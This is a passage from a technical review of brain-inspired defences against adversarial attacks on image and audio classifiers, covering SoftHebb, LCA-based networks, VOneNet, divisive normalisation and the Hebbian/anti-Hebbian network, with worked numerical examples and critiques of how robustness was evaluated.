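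All these figures come from the defence's designers. A more convincing test would average each gradient over a hundred or more random draws, or replace the random winner with its average output on the backward pass. Dhillon and Carlini used a similar substitution to settle whether stochastic activation pruning was robust.

### SoftHebb

Moraitis, Toichkin and colleagues (2021), in *SoftHebb*, softened the competition without making it random. No unit in their layer wins outright. Each receives a share of the total output, and the shares depend smoothly on the input. They scale the image $x$ and each unit's weights $w_k$ to length 1, so that the activation $u_k=w_k\cdot x$ measures how similar the image is to the unit's template. The output is

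$$y_k=\frac{e^{u_k+b_k}}{\sum_l e^{u_l+b_l}}$$

where $b_k$ is a learned bias. This is a softmax, and also a form of divisive normalisation, with an exponential drive in place of Heeger's squared one.

The base of the exponential controls how strongly the units compete. Suppose two units have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 and equal biases. With base $e$, the first unit's output is only 1.1 times the second's. With base 1,000, it is twice as large. Hard winner-take-all, in which only the best-matching unit has a nonzero output, is the limiting case as the base grows without bound.

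The layer learns without labels or backpropagated errors. After each image, every weight changes by

$$\Delta w_{ik}=\eta\,y_k\,(x_i-u_k w_{ik})$$

where $\eta$ is a small learning rate. This is a Hebbian rule, one that strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. The bracket is the part of the image that the template doesn't yet match, so each update turns the template towards the image, and units with a larger share of the output turn further. If the template already equals the image, then $u_k=1$ and nothing changes. Moraitis and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions about the data, the rule is in equilibrium when each template points along the average of one cluster of images. The biases come to reflect how common each cluster is.

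On MNIST, a SoftHebb network of 2,000 units reached 96.3% clean accuracy when each unit was labelled with the digit for which it most often had the largest output, and 97.8% when a linear classifier was trained on top. An ordinary network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, trained by backpropagation, reached 98.7%. After a single pass through the data, however, SoftHebb was ahead of the ordinary network. It also did slightly better than its hard winner-take-all version, mainly because it learned faster.

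Moraitis and colleagues attacked both networks with white-box PGD and reported that SoftHebb was significantly more robust, although neither network had any explicit defence. SoftHebb has no random parts at test time, so this attack doesn't need to average over random draws. They also described an effect they called deflection. To make SoftHebb label a 4 as a 0, the attacker had to make the image look like a 0 to a person, whereas the ordinary network mislabelled the image while it still looked like a 4.

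Deflection is some evidence against gradient masking, because a misleading gradient would be unlikely to produce a recognisable digit. Deflection also fits the learning rule, since a classifier that compares the image with average digits should change its answer when the image comes to resemble a different average. But PGD's success with large, visible changes doesn't prove that smaller ones would fail.

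The comparison was also easy to win because the other network was undefended. On MNIST, Croce and Hein found that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 88.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.3. MNIST is also an easier test for this kind of design. With ordinary training, k-WTA had scored 62.2% on MNIST under plain PGD, but only 13.1% on CIFAR-10, which Tramèr and colleagues later reduced to zero.

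## Networks modelled on the visual cortex, 2020 to 2023

SoftHebb and k-WTA take only the general idea of competition from the brain. Other networks copy a specific mechanism of the visual cortex in their first layer and leave the later layers unchanged. Some use inhibition between neurons with similar filters, and others use divisive normalisation. The largest gain in robustness to attack came from the cortex model's random noise, which involves no competition.

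### The locally competitive algorithm

The locally competitive algorithm (LCA), which Rozell and colleagues published in 2008, is a network that computes a sparse code. It minimises Olshausen and Field's objective, but gives each unit two numbers, an internal state $u_k$, comparable to a neuron's membrane potential, and an output $a_k$. In the version used by Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, these follow

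$$\tau\,\frac{du_k}{dt}=b_k-u_k-\sum_{n\ne k}G_{kn}\,a_n,\qquad a_k=\max(0,\,u_k-\lambda)$$

Here $b_k=\phi_k^\top x$ measures how well filter $\phi_k$ matches the image $x$, $G_{kn}=\phi_k^\top\phi_n$ is the overlap between two filters, and $\tau$ sets how fast the states change. Without the sum, each state would settle at $b_k$, and the layer would be an ordinary set of filters followed by a threshold. As in Olshausen and Field's network, the sum makes active units inhibit others in proportion to the overlap of their filters. Units with states below $\lambda$ don't inhibit others.

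Suppose two filters of length 1 have an overlap of 0.6, $\lambda$ is 0.2, and the image is identical to the first filter. The first unit settles at a state of 1.0 and an output of 0.8. The second filter matches the image at 0.6, but only because it resembles the first. Inhibition of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 lowers the second unit's state to 0.12, which is below the threshold, so its output is zero. Without inhibition, its output would be 0.4.

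The layer repeats this update until its outputs settle. Paiton and colleagues used 75 to 120 steps for their networks trained on natural images. A white-box attacker has to backpropagate through every step, and Athalye and colleagues had listed long repeated computation as a cause of gradient masking.

### How inhibition curves a unit's response

The output of an ordinary unit depends only on how well its filter matches the image. A change to the image perpendicular to the filter doesn't affect the output, so all the images that produce a given output lie on a flat surface, called an iso-response surface. In an LCA layer this surface is curved, because a change perpendicular to one unit's filter can activate a second unit, which then inhibits the first.

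In the same example, the second filter can be written as $\phi_2=0.6\,\phi_1+0.8\,\nu$, where $\nu$ is a pattern of length 1 perpendicular to $\phi_1$. If an attacker adds $0.5\,\nu$ to the image, both filters match it at 1.0 and both units settle at an output of 0.5. The first unit's output has dropped from 0.8 to 0.5, although its filter matches the image as well as before. Restoring it to 0.8 would require 1.3 times as much of $\phi_1$ in the image, so the surface bends away from the origin.

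Paiton and colleagues measured this for 100 units, each in 600 two-dimensional slices of image space. They found outward bending in nearly all slices relevant to the data, and more of it when the layer had more filters per pixel.

The bend in the iso-response surface changes the direction of a gradient attack, because the gradient is always perpendicular to that surface. To raise an ordinary unit's output, the attack adds a copy of the unit's filter, whatever else is in the image. In an LCA layer, it also removes the patterns that activate competing units. At the point in the example where both outputs are 0.5, the best direction is $\phi_1-0.75\,\nu$. Paiton and colleagues therefore predicted that perturbations would look more like the patterns the units had learned, and so more like a real change of class.

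A bent surface doesn't make a unit's output harder to change, though. In the example, a small step along $\phi_1-0.75\,\nu$ changes the first unit's output by 1.25 times the length of the step. For an ordinary unit with the same filter, the factor is at most 1. With two active units whose filters overlap by $g$, it is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-g^2}}$$

which reaches 2.3 at an overlap of 0.9. Inhibition subtracts what similar filters have in common, so each output comes to depend on the small differences between them. Paiton and colleagues acknowledged that their geometric argument doesn't directly address the size of the perturbation an attacker needs, and they relied on experiments for that.

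### Distances to a confident mistake

Paiton and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on MNIST and on cropped, greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The first layer was either a locally competitive algorithm (LCA) layer trained without labels or an ordinary layer, and both versions had the same number of trainable weights. The attack chose a wrong class at random and changed every pixel by 0.005 per step in the direction that favoured that class. It had no limit on the total change to the image, and stopped when the network assigned 90% confidence to the wrong class. Paiton and colleagues compared the two networks by the mean squared difference between the original and final images. They also rescaled the logits so that 90% confidence was roughly comparable between the networks.

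In all but one comparison of two-layer networks, attacks needed larger perturbations on average to fool the version with LCA. The effect was smaller on CIFAR-10 and with deeper classifiers. On MNIST the altered digits often resembled the target class, much like the deflection in SoftHebb, but on CIFAR-10 the perturbations had no recognisable relation to the target class. Paiton and colleagues report in their appendix that clean accuracy on MNIST was nearly equal with and without LCA, between 98.0% and 98.8%. On CIFAR-10 the LCA networks scored 56% to 69%, one to five points below their counterparts.

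These distances are weaker evidence than robust accuracy at a fixed budget. An attack that moves every pixel at every step and stops at 90% confidence isn't designed to find the nearest adversarial example, so the measured distance could be larger because the attack took a longer route. Paiton and colleagues partly addressed this by running the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is designed to keep the perturbation small, on two-layer MNIST networks, with similar results. They also inspected the gradients by hand for signs of masking. But they expected a single LCA layer to be less effective with deeper classifiers or more complicated data.

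### LCANets under different attacks

In *LCANets*, Teti, Kenyon and colleagues (2022) put an LCA layer at the front of standard convolutional networks. According to Teti's conference slides, earlier sparse-coding defences had mostly faced attacks computed with little or no knowledge of the sparse layer. The new tests included attacks computed with full knowledge of it.

| Test | Data | Result for the LCA front end |
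|---|---|---|
| Common corruptions (noise, blur, fog and similar damage) | CIFAR-10-C | More accurate than standard networks |
| Black-box attack that estimates gradients from queries | UCF-101 | Competitive |
| White-box PGD | UCF-101 | Not robust |
| Front end added to an adversarially trained network | CIFAR-10 | More robust than the adversarially trained network alone |

UCF-101 consists of video clips labelled by action, so the two direct attack tests concern video rather than still images. The white-box result is the most informative of the four. A successful PGD attack shows a real weakness, so gradient masking can't explain the result. Teti and colleagues likewise conclude that a sparse coding layer gives little protection when the attacker has full access to the network, although earlier researchers had supposed otherwise.

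The gain over adversarial training alone is more promising, but it needs testing against stronger attacks. k-WTA also seemed to strengthen adversarial training until Tramèr and colleagues' attack reduced the combined defence's accuracy to 0.16%.

### One competitive layer against two

Part of the same group later applied the design to sound. Dibbo, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *LCANETS++*, trained networks with two convolutional layers to tell apart the spoken words "yes", "no" and "stop". LCANet replaces the first layer with an LCA layer and LCANet++ replaces both, with batch normalisation in between. The attacker perturbs the sound's frequency features instead of pixels, so the budgets aren't comparable with those for images. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

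| Attack | Network | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.016 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | Ordinary | 86.6 | 43.9 | 19.6 | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| | LCANet | 93.9 | 26.1 | 12.3 | 9.2 | 6.2 |
| | LCANet++ | 95.0 | 67.9 | 41.8 | 41.7 | 41.4 |
| PGD | Ordinary | 86.6 | 38.2 | 14.7 | 7.3 | 2.5 |
| | LCANet | 93.9 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| | LCANet++ | 95.0 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |

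LCANet with a single competitive layer did much worse than the ordinary network under PGD, scoring 2.8% against 38.2% at the smallest perturbation budget, although it was more accurate on clean sounds. It was also more accurate under random noise, scoring 93.8% against 86.4% with Gaussian noise of nominal size 0.01 on the same features. A possible explanation is that inhibition between units with overlapping filters makes them sensitive to small differences, which an attacker can target but random noise rarely lines up with.

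The second competitive layer in LCANet++ appears to reverse the result, but the figures show two standard signs of gradient masking. From a budget of 0.016 upwards, the one-step attack lowers accuracy more than PGD does, and tripling the budget from 0.01 to 0.03 lowers accuracy under PGD by only 2.1 points. Gradients that pass through two long loops with thresholds may be of little use to the attack.

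Dibbo and colleagues also ran a black-box attack, which trained a substitute network on the target's outputs and transferred perturbations from it. LCANet++ kept 94.8% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.01. But the attack barely lowered any network's accuracy, and its results for all three were within half a percentage point of those for Gaussian noise of the same nominal size. It therefore provides almost no evidence about whether adversarial examples exist. The multi-layer design still needs to be tested with a strong score-based attack, or with a PGD attack that uses a smoother substitute for the LCA layers on the backward pass.

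### VOneNet and its noise

Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, found that across 30 ImageNet networks, those whose internal activations better predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1 also kept more accuracy under weak white-box attacks ($r=0.85$, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks). They therefore built VOneNet by replacing the first block of standard networks with a fixed model of V1 and training the remaining layers on ImageNet in the usual way.

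The V1 model processes an image in three steps.

1. It applies 512 channels of Gabor filters, which are striped patches like the preferred stimuli of V1 cells. Their sizes, orientations and stripe widths follow the distributions that experimenters measured in monkeys.
2. Half of the channels imitate simple cells and apply a ReLU. The other half imitate complex cells, which combine two filters with shifted stripes, so that the response depends little on exactly where the stripes fall.
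3. It adds random noise to every activation, with a variance equal to the activation itself: $r=a+\sqrt{a}\,z$, where $z$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution.

The noise imitates the variability of real neurons, which respond differently each time an animal sees the same image. Dapello and colleagues scaled the activations to match the number of spikes in 25 milliseconds, which averages 0.324 when a stimulus is present. At that level the noise has a standard deviation of 0.57, nearly twice the signal. None of the three steps involves competition between units, because each unit's output depends only on its own filters and its own noise.

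They built three VOneNets and studied the one based on ResNet50, a 50-layer network, most closely. The attack was PGD under all three norms, with each gradient averaged over ten draws of the noise. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Network | Clean | White-box attacks | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 75.6 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| Adversarial training (ℓ∞, 4/255) | 62.4 | 52.3 | 32.3 |
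| Training on adversarial noise and stylised images | 74.1 | 17.3 | 52.6 |
| VOneNet (ResNet50) | 71.7 | 51.1 | 40.0 |

VOneNet was nearly as accurate under attack as the adversarially trained network, but the perturbation budgets were small. The ℓ∞ budgets were 1/1020 and 1/255, a sixteenth and a quarter of the customary 4/255, and the ℓ2 budgets were 0.15 and 0.6 instead of 3.0. Dapello and colleagues note that the weaker perturbations in each norm were well below the level a person could notice. Even so, the attacks lowered VOneNet's accuracy by about 21 points and the adversarially trained network's by only 10. VOneNet came close because its clean accuracy was higher, and the gap would probably widen at customary budgets.

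Dapello and colleagues then removed parts of the V1 model one at a time and retrained the network. Removing the noise lowered white-box accuracy by 30.6 points, to 20.5%, eliminating all but about four of the 34.7 points VOneNet had gained over ResNet50. No other removal lowered accuracy by more than 4.5 points. Drawing the filters from uniform distributions, rather than those measured in monkeys, made no detectable difference.

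Dapello and colleagues added VOneNet's noise to an ordinary ResNet50 after its first block. This produced less than half of VOneNet's gain, averaged over attacks and corruptions. The filters and noise in VOneNet work much better together than their separate effects would suggest.

Noise had made stochastic activation pruning look robust when it wasn't, so its role in VOneNets needs a separate check. Dapello and colleagues trained a VOneNet with noise, then switched the noise off for the attack and the test. The network kept more than half of its gain in white-box accuracy. With the noise off, the attacker has exact gradients, so this part of the gain is much harder to attribute to a weakened attack. Training with noise seems to have made the later layers less sensitive to small changes in the V1 model's output. The rest of the gain depends on noise during the attack, and averaging gradients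 over more than ten noise draws per step might reduce it. In two further checks, accuracy fell to 0% when the perturbation budget was large enough, and more PGD steps always made the attack stronger, as expected if the attack works properly.

The noise experiment also weakens the argument from the original correlation. Dapello and colleagues point out that VOneNets with and without noise predict V1 responses about equally well but differ by 30 points under attack. Resemblance to V1, at least as measured by average responses, is therefore a poor guide to which features of the cortex would help a defence.

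### Divisive normalisation in VOneNet

Dapello and colleagues had suggested divisive normalisation as a next step. Cirincione, Verrier and colleagues added it to the simulated V1 stage in *Implementing Divisive Normalization in CNNs Improves Robustness to Common Image Corruptions* (2022). Their network, VOneNetDN, kept 99% of the base model's clean accuracy and was 18% more accurate on images with common corruptions. Both figures are relative, so if the base model had 40% accuracy on corrupted images, VOneNetDN would have about 47%. The base model is a standard network without a simulated V1, so the 18% gain doesn't isolate the effect of divisive normalisation.

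The 18% gain is for common corruptions, not adversarial perturbations. Later descriptions can make this unclear. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), which adds a model of earlier visual processing before the simulated cortex, attributes white-box robustness to simulated V1 and then "further gains in robustness" to divisive normalisation, so a reader could easily think the second claim also covers attacks.

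Robustness to image corruptions does not predict robustness to adversarial attacks. In Dapello and colleagues' tests, adversarial training raised accuracy under white-box attacks by 36 points but lowered it on corrupted images by 6.5. Training on adversarial noise and stylised images raised accuracy on corrupted images by nearly 14 points but by less than one under attack. Removing VOneNet's noise slightly improved its accuracy on corrupted images but sharply reduced it under attack.

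Division plausibly helps in particular with corruptions such as fog and low contrast, which weaken all the activations in a region together, because dividing by the pooled activity restores much of their original scale. An adversarial perturbation changes some activations relative to others, and dividing them all by the same value leaves their ratios unchanged. Cirincione and colleagues also found that VOneNetDN matched primate V1 better in its responses to contrast and to surrounding patterns, but not in all other properties.

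### Divisive normalisation throughout AlexNet

Miller, Chung and Miller (2022), in *Divisive Feature Normalization Improves Image Recognition Performance in AlexNet*, studied divisive normalisation in an otherwise standard AlexNet. AlexNet's original local response normalisation used fixed constants and a small window of neighbouring channels. In their version, the channels of a layer are arranged along a line, competition between two channels weakens exponentially with the distance between them, and the network learns the normalisation parameters.

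Adding this step generally raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet by one to two percentage points, both in networks with batch normalisation and in those without other normalisation. Ren and colleagues had mostly compared the step and batch normalisation as alternatives instead of combining them.

Miller and colleagues also measured how each kind of layer changed the sparsity of activations. The divisive layers made activations sparser, which fits the idea that a pooled divisor favours a few strong activations. Batch, layer and group normalisation (which pools over groups of channels) made them less sparse. In the network's final layer, however, activations were least sparse without any normalisation, sparser with divisive normalisation alone, and sparsest with the standard methods alone. Adding division to earlier layers is therefore not a reliable way to get sparse activations deep in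 a network.

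## The Hebbian/anti-Hebbian network of 2022 and how it works

Most of the cortex-inspired networks changed only the first layer of a classifier. In *Neuro-Inspired Deep Neural Networks with Sparse, Strong Activations*, Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow (2022) changed the first six layers and how those layers learn. All three belonged to the Santa Barbara group that had built the sparse-coding front ends. In *Structural Defense Techniques in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Bakiskan (2022) explains that the group now wanted a component that could replace any layer.

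The result was the Hebbian/anti-Hebbian (HaH) network, which is meant to produce a few strong activations in each layer. It needs no iterative sparse coding, so an image passes through it once, as in any convolutional network.

Cekic and colleagues started from VGG-16, a plain chain of convolutional layers, and trained it on CIFAR-10. They avoided the more modern ResNet because its shortcut connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, make it harder to interpret a network built from the bottom up. They turned each of the first six layers into a HaH block and kept batch normalisation in the later ones.

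### One block, step by step

A HaH block applies its filters, sets negative results to zero, divides, and then thresholds. For filter $k$ at one location, the activation before division is

$$y_k(\mathrm{loc})=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{w_k^\top x(\mathrm{loc})}{\|w_k\|_2}\right)$$

where $x(\mathrm{loc})$ is the patch of the block's input under the filter and $w_k$ holds the filter's weights. The maximum with zero is the usual ReLU. Dividing by $\|w_k\|_2$, the length of the weight vector, is called implicit weight normalisation. It has the same effect as giving every filter unit norm, but training can leave the stored weights at any length.

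Without this normalisation, a filter could win a competition just by having large weights. For an input of (1, 2), the filters (0.3, 0.4) and (10, 0) have raw outputs of 1.1 and 10. After normalisation, the outputs are 2.2 and 1.0, and the first filter wins because it points in nearly the same direction as the input. In general, a positive activation equals $\|x\|_2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the filter and the patch. Unit norm also means that an attacker can change any first-layer filter's response by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt D$.

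The block then applies divisive normalisation. With $N$ filters, the average activation at a location is

$$M(\mathrm{loc})=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}y_k(\mathrm{loc})$$

and $M_{max}$ is the largest value of $M(\mathrm{loc})$ anywhere in the image. The normalised activation is

$$z_k(\mathrm{loc})=\frac{y_k(\mathrm{loc})}{\sigma M_{max}+(1-\sigma)M(\mathrm{loc})}$$

The setting $\sigma$ ranges from 0, where each location is divided by its own average, to 1, where the whole image is divided by one number. Cekic and colleagues included $M_{max}$ to suppress locations that contain only noise. It serves the same purpose as the fixed constant in Heeger's equation, but changes with the image.

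Last comes the per-channel threshold:

$$o_k(\mathrm{loc})=\begin{cases}z_k(\mathrm{loc}) & \text{if } z_k(\mathrm{loc})\ge\tau_k\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The block computes $\tau_k$ separately for each channel and each image. In their experiments, Cekic and colleagues set it to the 80th percentile of the channel's values, which keeps the top 20%. They mention the channel's mean as a simpler choice that also works well but lets more activations through.

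This threshold is close to k-WTA applied separately in each channel with a sparsity ratio of 0.2, so it has the same kind of jump at the cut-off. The formula doesn't create a gap between the values above and below the cut-off, because the percentile is set by wherever the channel's values lie. Even when a channel's pattern is absent from the image, the channel keeps the 20% of locations that match best, as long as that many are positive.

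### Four filters and three locations

Suppose a block has four filters, $\sigma=0.1$, and $M_{max}=1.5$. Location A has the strongest average in the image. Location B has the same pattern of activations at a tenth of the strength, and only filter 2 responds at location C.

| Location | Activations $y$ | $M(\mathrm{loc})$ | Divisor | Normalised activations $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1, 1, 0) | 1.5 | 0.15 + 1.35 = 1.5 | (2.67, 0.67, 0.67, 0) |
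| B | (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.15 | 0.15 + 0.135 = 0.285 | (1.40, 0.35, 0.35, 0) |
| C | (0, 0.9, 0, 0) | 0.225 | 0.15 + 0.2025 = 0.3525 | (0, 2.55, 0, 0) |

Before division, filter 2's activation was slightly stronger at A than at C, 1 against 0.9. After division, it is almost four times as strong at C as at A, because the divisor at A includes filter 1's strong response, while no other filter responds strongly at C.

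The threshold compares locations within a channel. If it keeps one location in three, filter 2 now has a nonzero output only at C, and filters 1 and 3 only at A. The block outputs (2.67, 0, 0.67, 0) at A, all zeros at B, and (0, 2.55, 0, 0) at C. Without the division, the same rule would have kept filter 2 at A and left only zeros at C.

Replacing the division with batch normalisation would also have left C empty, because batch normalisation preserves a channel's ranking of locations if the learned scale is positive. The HaH division can change that ranking because its divisor varies by location. Channels compete only through this change in ranking and through training.

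### Division leaves the ratios at a location alone

All channels at one location share a divisor, so for any two of them

$$\frac{z_j(\mathrm{loc})}{z_k(\mathrm{loc})}=\frac{y_j(\mathrm{loc})}{y_k(\mathrm{loc})}$$

At A, filter 1 is four times as strong as filter 2 both before and after division, so division can't by itself make activations sparser across channels. Cekic and colleagues measure sparsity with the Hoyer ratio, the sum of the activations at a location divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. Lower values mean sparser activations. At A, the ratio stays at 1.41 after division. The threshold then removes filter 2 and lowers the ratio to 1.21.

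This is a deduction from the equation, and it sits awkwardly with the paper's description, in which divisive normalisation increases sparsity by letting larger activations suppress smaller ones. They do suppress them, but each strong activation shrinks by the same factor. Heeger's version behaves differently because it squares the drives before dividing, which would turn A's ratio of 4 to 1 into 16 to 1. (The softmax in the group's later tilted exponential layer changes the ratios too.)

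The division can still increase sparsity indirectly, by changing which responses the threshold removes. If all four filters respond at 0.9 at another location, D, the divisor there is 0.96 and filter 2's output is 0.94. At C, the same activation before division gives an output of 2.55. Filter 2's response is therefore more likely to pass the threshold where it responds alone, so the block's output favours locations that were already sparse.

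Because the filters share a divisor, an attacker can also affect filter 2 indirectly. If the other three filters at C are on the verge of responding, raising each to 0.04 lowers filter 2's normalised activation from 2.55 to 2.37, even though filter 2 matches the image as well as before. This could matter when an activation is close to its threshold.

### Rescaling the input changes nothing

If every number in the block's input doubles, then $y_k$, $M(\mathrm{loc})$ and $M_{max}$ all double. The factor of two cancels in $z$, so the thresholds, which the block computes from $z$, also stay the same. Cekic and colleagues point out this scale invariance. It requires the filters to have no added constant, and the formula for $y_k$ has none.

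The first HaH block is already invariant to the scale of its input, so the whole classifier is too. Multiplying all the input numbers by 0.5, for example, can't change the predicted class. Dimming a real image only approximates this rescaling, because image software usually subtracts a constant from the pixel values before the first layer. A loss of contrast moves pixels towards grey, which is equivalent to rescaling them and adding a constant, and only filters whose weights add up to zero are unaffected by the constant.

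For an attacker, the invariance means that the size of a perturbation matters only relative to the image. If $f$ is the classifier, then

$$f\!\left(\tfrac12x+\delta\right)=f(x+2\delta)$$

so halving an input's values has the same effect as doubling the perturbation budget, apart from the limits on pixel values. Scale invariance is useful against fading but offers no protection against a perturbation of fixed size, and faint images are easier targets than strong ones.

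### Faint locations become stronger

B's activations were 10% as strong as A's before division and are 53% as strong after it. In general, if a location's average activation is a fraction $r$ of the strongest location's, then after division the fraction is

$$\frac{r}{\sigma+(1-\sigma)r}$$

This curve rises steeply and then levels off, much as a V1 cell's response does when contrast increases. At $\sigma=0.1$ it reaches one half when $r$ is 9%.

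| Strength before division, relative to the strongest location | After, σ = 0 | After, σ = 0.1 | After, σ = 0.5 | After, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 91% | 67% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% | 53% | 18% | 10% |
| 1% | 100% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The column for $\sigma=0$ shows that without $M_{max}$, every location that responded at all, including patches of near-uniform sky, would end up with the same average activation. The term $\sigma M_{max}$ keeps the divisor from falling below that value. With $\sigma=0.1$, normalisation can increase a location's activation relative to that of the strongest location by at most a factor of ten.

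Division amplifies perturbations at a faint location along with the signal. If an attacker changes one activation by 0.04, about the most possible for a 3-by-3 first-layer filter at 2/255, and the divisors stay fixed, the change becomes 0.027 at A and 0.14 at B. The perturbation at B is no larger relative to B's own signal than before. But the next layer sums activations from neighbouring locations, and relative to A's signal, B's perturbation is about five times as large in that sum as it would be without the division.

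A faint location can pass the threshold while a stronger one fails. At a location with activations (1, 1, 1, 3), whose average of 1.5 is the same as A's, filter 1's activation falls from 1 to 0.67. At B it rises from 0.4 to 1.40. A threshold between 0.67 and 1.40 therefore keeps only the activation at B, which was originally the weaker one and on which a perturbation of a given size has a larger relative effect. The equations show that this can happen, but how often it does in a trained network would have to be measured.

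The protection $M_{max}$ provides also depends on the image having a strong location somewhere. If B were the strongest, $M_{max}$ would be 0.15, and B's normalised activations would be (2.67, 0.67, 0.67, 0), the same as A's. A fixed constant of the kind Heeger used would have kept B weak, but the network would have lost scale invariance. Raising $\sigma$ limits the amplification of faint locations within an image, but it also weakens the competition between channels, because more of the divisor is the same everywhere.

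An attacker could try to alter $M_{max}$, which appears in every divisor in the image, but would gain little at the published setting. Raising $M_{max}$ from 1.5 to 1.54 changes B's divisor only from 0.285 to 0.289.

### Rewarding the strongest activations during training

Since the division preserves ratios, the filters themselves have to produce unequal activations. Cekic and colleagues encourage this with an extra training cost in each HaH block. They sort the $N$ activations at a location from largest to smallest, $y^{(1)}\ge y^{(2)}\ge\dots\ge y^{(N)}$, and compute

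$$L_{block}(\mathrm{loc})=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}y^{(k)}(\mathrm{loc})-\lambda\,\frac{1}{N-K}\sum_{k=K+1}^{N}y^{(k)}(\mathrm{loc})$$

Training aims to maximise the average of the top $K$ activations minus $\lambda$ times the average of the rest. The formula uses the activations before division, so a filter's response does not count for more when it responds alone.

With $K=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, location A scores $4-0.1\times\tfrac23=3.93$, B scores 0.39 and C scores 0.9. The block's overall value, $L_{block}$, is the mean over all locations and images, and the network as a whole minimises

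$$L=L_{disc}-\sum_{\text{HaH blocks}}\alpha_{block}\,L_{block}$$

Here $L_{disc}$ is the standard cross-entropy loss on the labels, and $\alpha_{block}$ weights each block's term, $L_{block}$. Because $L_{block}$ is subtracted, increasing it lowers the total loss.

Like SoftHebb, the network is named after Hebbian learning. The group had already used competitive Hebbian learning to produce sparse codes without labels in *Learning Sparse, Distributed Representations using the Hebbian Principle* (Wadhwa and Madhow, 2016). In the 2022 network, the top $K$ filters get a Hebbian update that makes them respond more strongly to the same patch next time. The other filters get an anti-Hebbian update, which makes them respond less strongly.

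Cekic (2022), in *Robust Learning Techniques for Deep Neural Networks*, derives the direction of these updates. For a positive activation,

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial w}=\frac{1}{\|w\|_2}\left(x-\frac{w^\top x}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w\right)$$

The bracket is the part of the input patch perpendicular to the filter. Adding a little of it to the weights turns the filter towards the patch. Suppose the filter is (1, 0) and the patch is (0.6, 0.8), which gives an activation of 0.6. The bracket is then (0, 0.8). Adding 0.1 times the bracket changes the filter to (1, 0.08) and raises the activation to 0.66, while subtracting the same amount lowers the activation to 0.53.

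For a filter of unit length, the bracketed term is the same as in SoftHebb's learning rule. However, SoftHebb turns filters further toward the input the better they match it, while the HaH cost weights the top $K$ filters equally and pushes the others away.

That push is weak at the published settings. With $K$ at 10% of the filters and $\lambda=0.1$, the cost function gives each top activation about 90 times the weight of each of the others. Activations that the ReLU has set to zero get no push. Training therefore mostly strengthens the top activations.

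Cekic argues that better alignment makes the top activations more resilient to noise and perturbations. This is the earlier argument for strong activations, except that training now makes them strong. But the loss has no margin term. It may widen the gap between winning and losing neurons at a location, whereas the per-channel threshold requires a gap between locations within a channel.

The HaH objective doesn't stop filters from duplicating each other. At a single location, it would be highest if all $K$ winning filters were aligned with the input patch. Sparse coding and LCA prevent this through inhibition between overlapping units. A HaH block relies on the classification loss and the small anti-Hebbian term to keep its filters different.

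### How an early version cheated

When Cekic and colleagues first tried the Hebbian cost, the network satisfied it through a shortcut that Bakiskan calls cheating. The early layers adjusted their weights so that a fixed subset of channels was highly active for almost every image. These strong activations satisfied the cost but carried almost no information about the class, and the network used the remaining channels to classify the images.

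The problem arose because one block's cost function could change the blocks before it. An activation can't exceed the length of its input patch, $\|x\|_2$, but earlier blocks can make that patch longer. They can easily do this by concentrating activity in the same few channels. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have the same average, but the first is twice as long. Bakiskan describes an avalanche that built up from layer to layer.

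The remedy was to stop the gradient of each Hebbian cost, $L_{block}$, at its own block, so that it adjusts only that block's filters. Each cost can then only match those filters to the input they receive. The cross-entropy loss still adjusts the whole network. The formula for the total loss doesn't show this restriction on the Hebbian gradients. Weight normalisation also prevents a layer from raising its score indefinitely by enlarging its weights.

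### The published settings

Cekic and colleagues used $\sigma=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.1$ in all six HaH blocks, set $K$ to 10% of each block's filters, and kept 20% of the activations. Only the weight of the Hebbian cost varied between blocks. The counts in this table come from applying those percentages to the standard VGG-16 layers for a 32-by-32 image.

| Block | Filters | Top filters rewarded ($K$) | Locations per channel | Locations kept per channel | $\alpha_{block}$ |
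|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | about 6 | 1,024 | about 205 | 0.0045 |
| 2 | 64 | about 6 | 1,024 | about 205 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 128 | about 13 | 256 | about 51 | 0.0013 |
| 4 | 128 | about 13 | 256 | about 51 | 0.0010 |
| 5 | 256 | about 26 | 64 | about 13 | 0.0008 |
| 6 | 256 | about 26 | 64 | about 13 | 0.0005 |

The 20% applies within each channel, not at each location. In the first block, an average of about 13 of the 64 channels stay active at a location, but some locations can have many more and others none. More than 20% of the next layer's input may also be nonzero, because after blocks 2 and 4 VGG-16 shrinks each channel by keeping the largest value in every 2-by-2 square. If the remaining activations are spread out, up to 80% of the squares contain one.

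The network was trained for 100 passes through CIFAR-10 using the Adam optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.001 that fell tenfold after 60 passes and again after 80. Cekic and colleagues added no noise or adversarial examples to the training images, so that any gain in robustness would come from the design. Their comparison network was a VGG-16 with the same weight normalisation but none of the other changes. Cekic also describes a released toolbox for the PyTorch programming library, in which the cost function, the division and the threshold are separate components that other researchers can combine.

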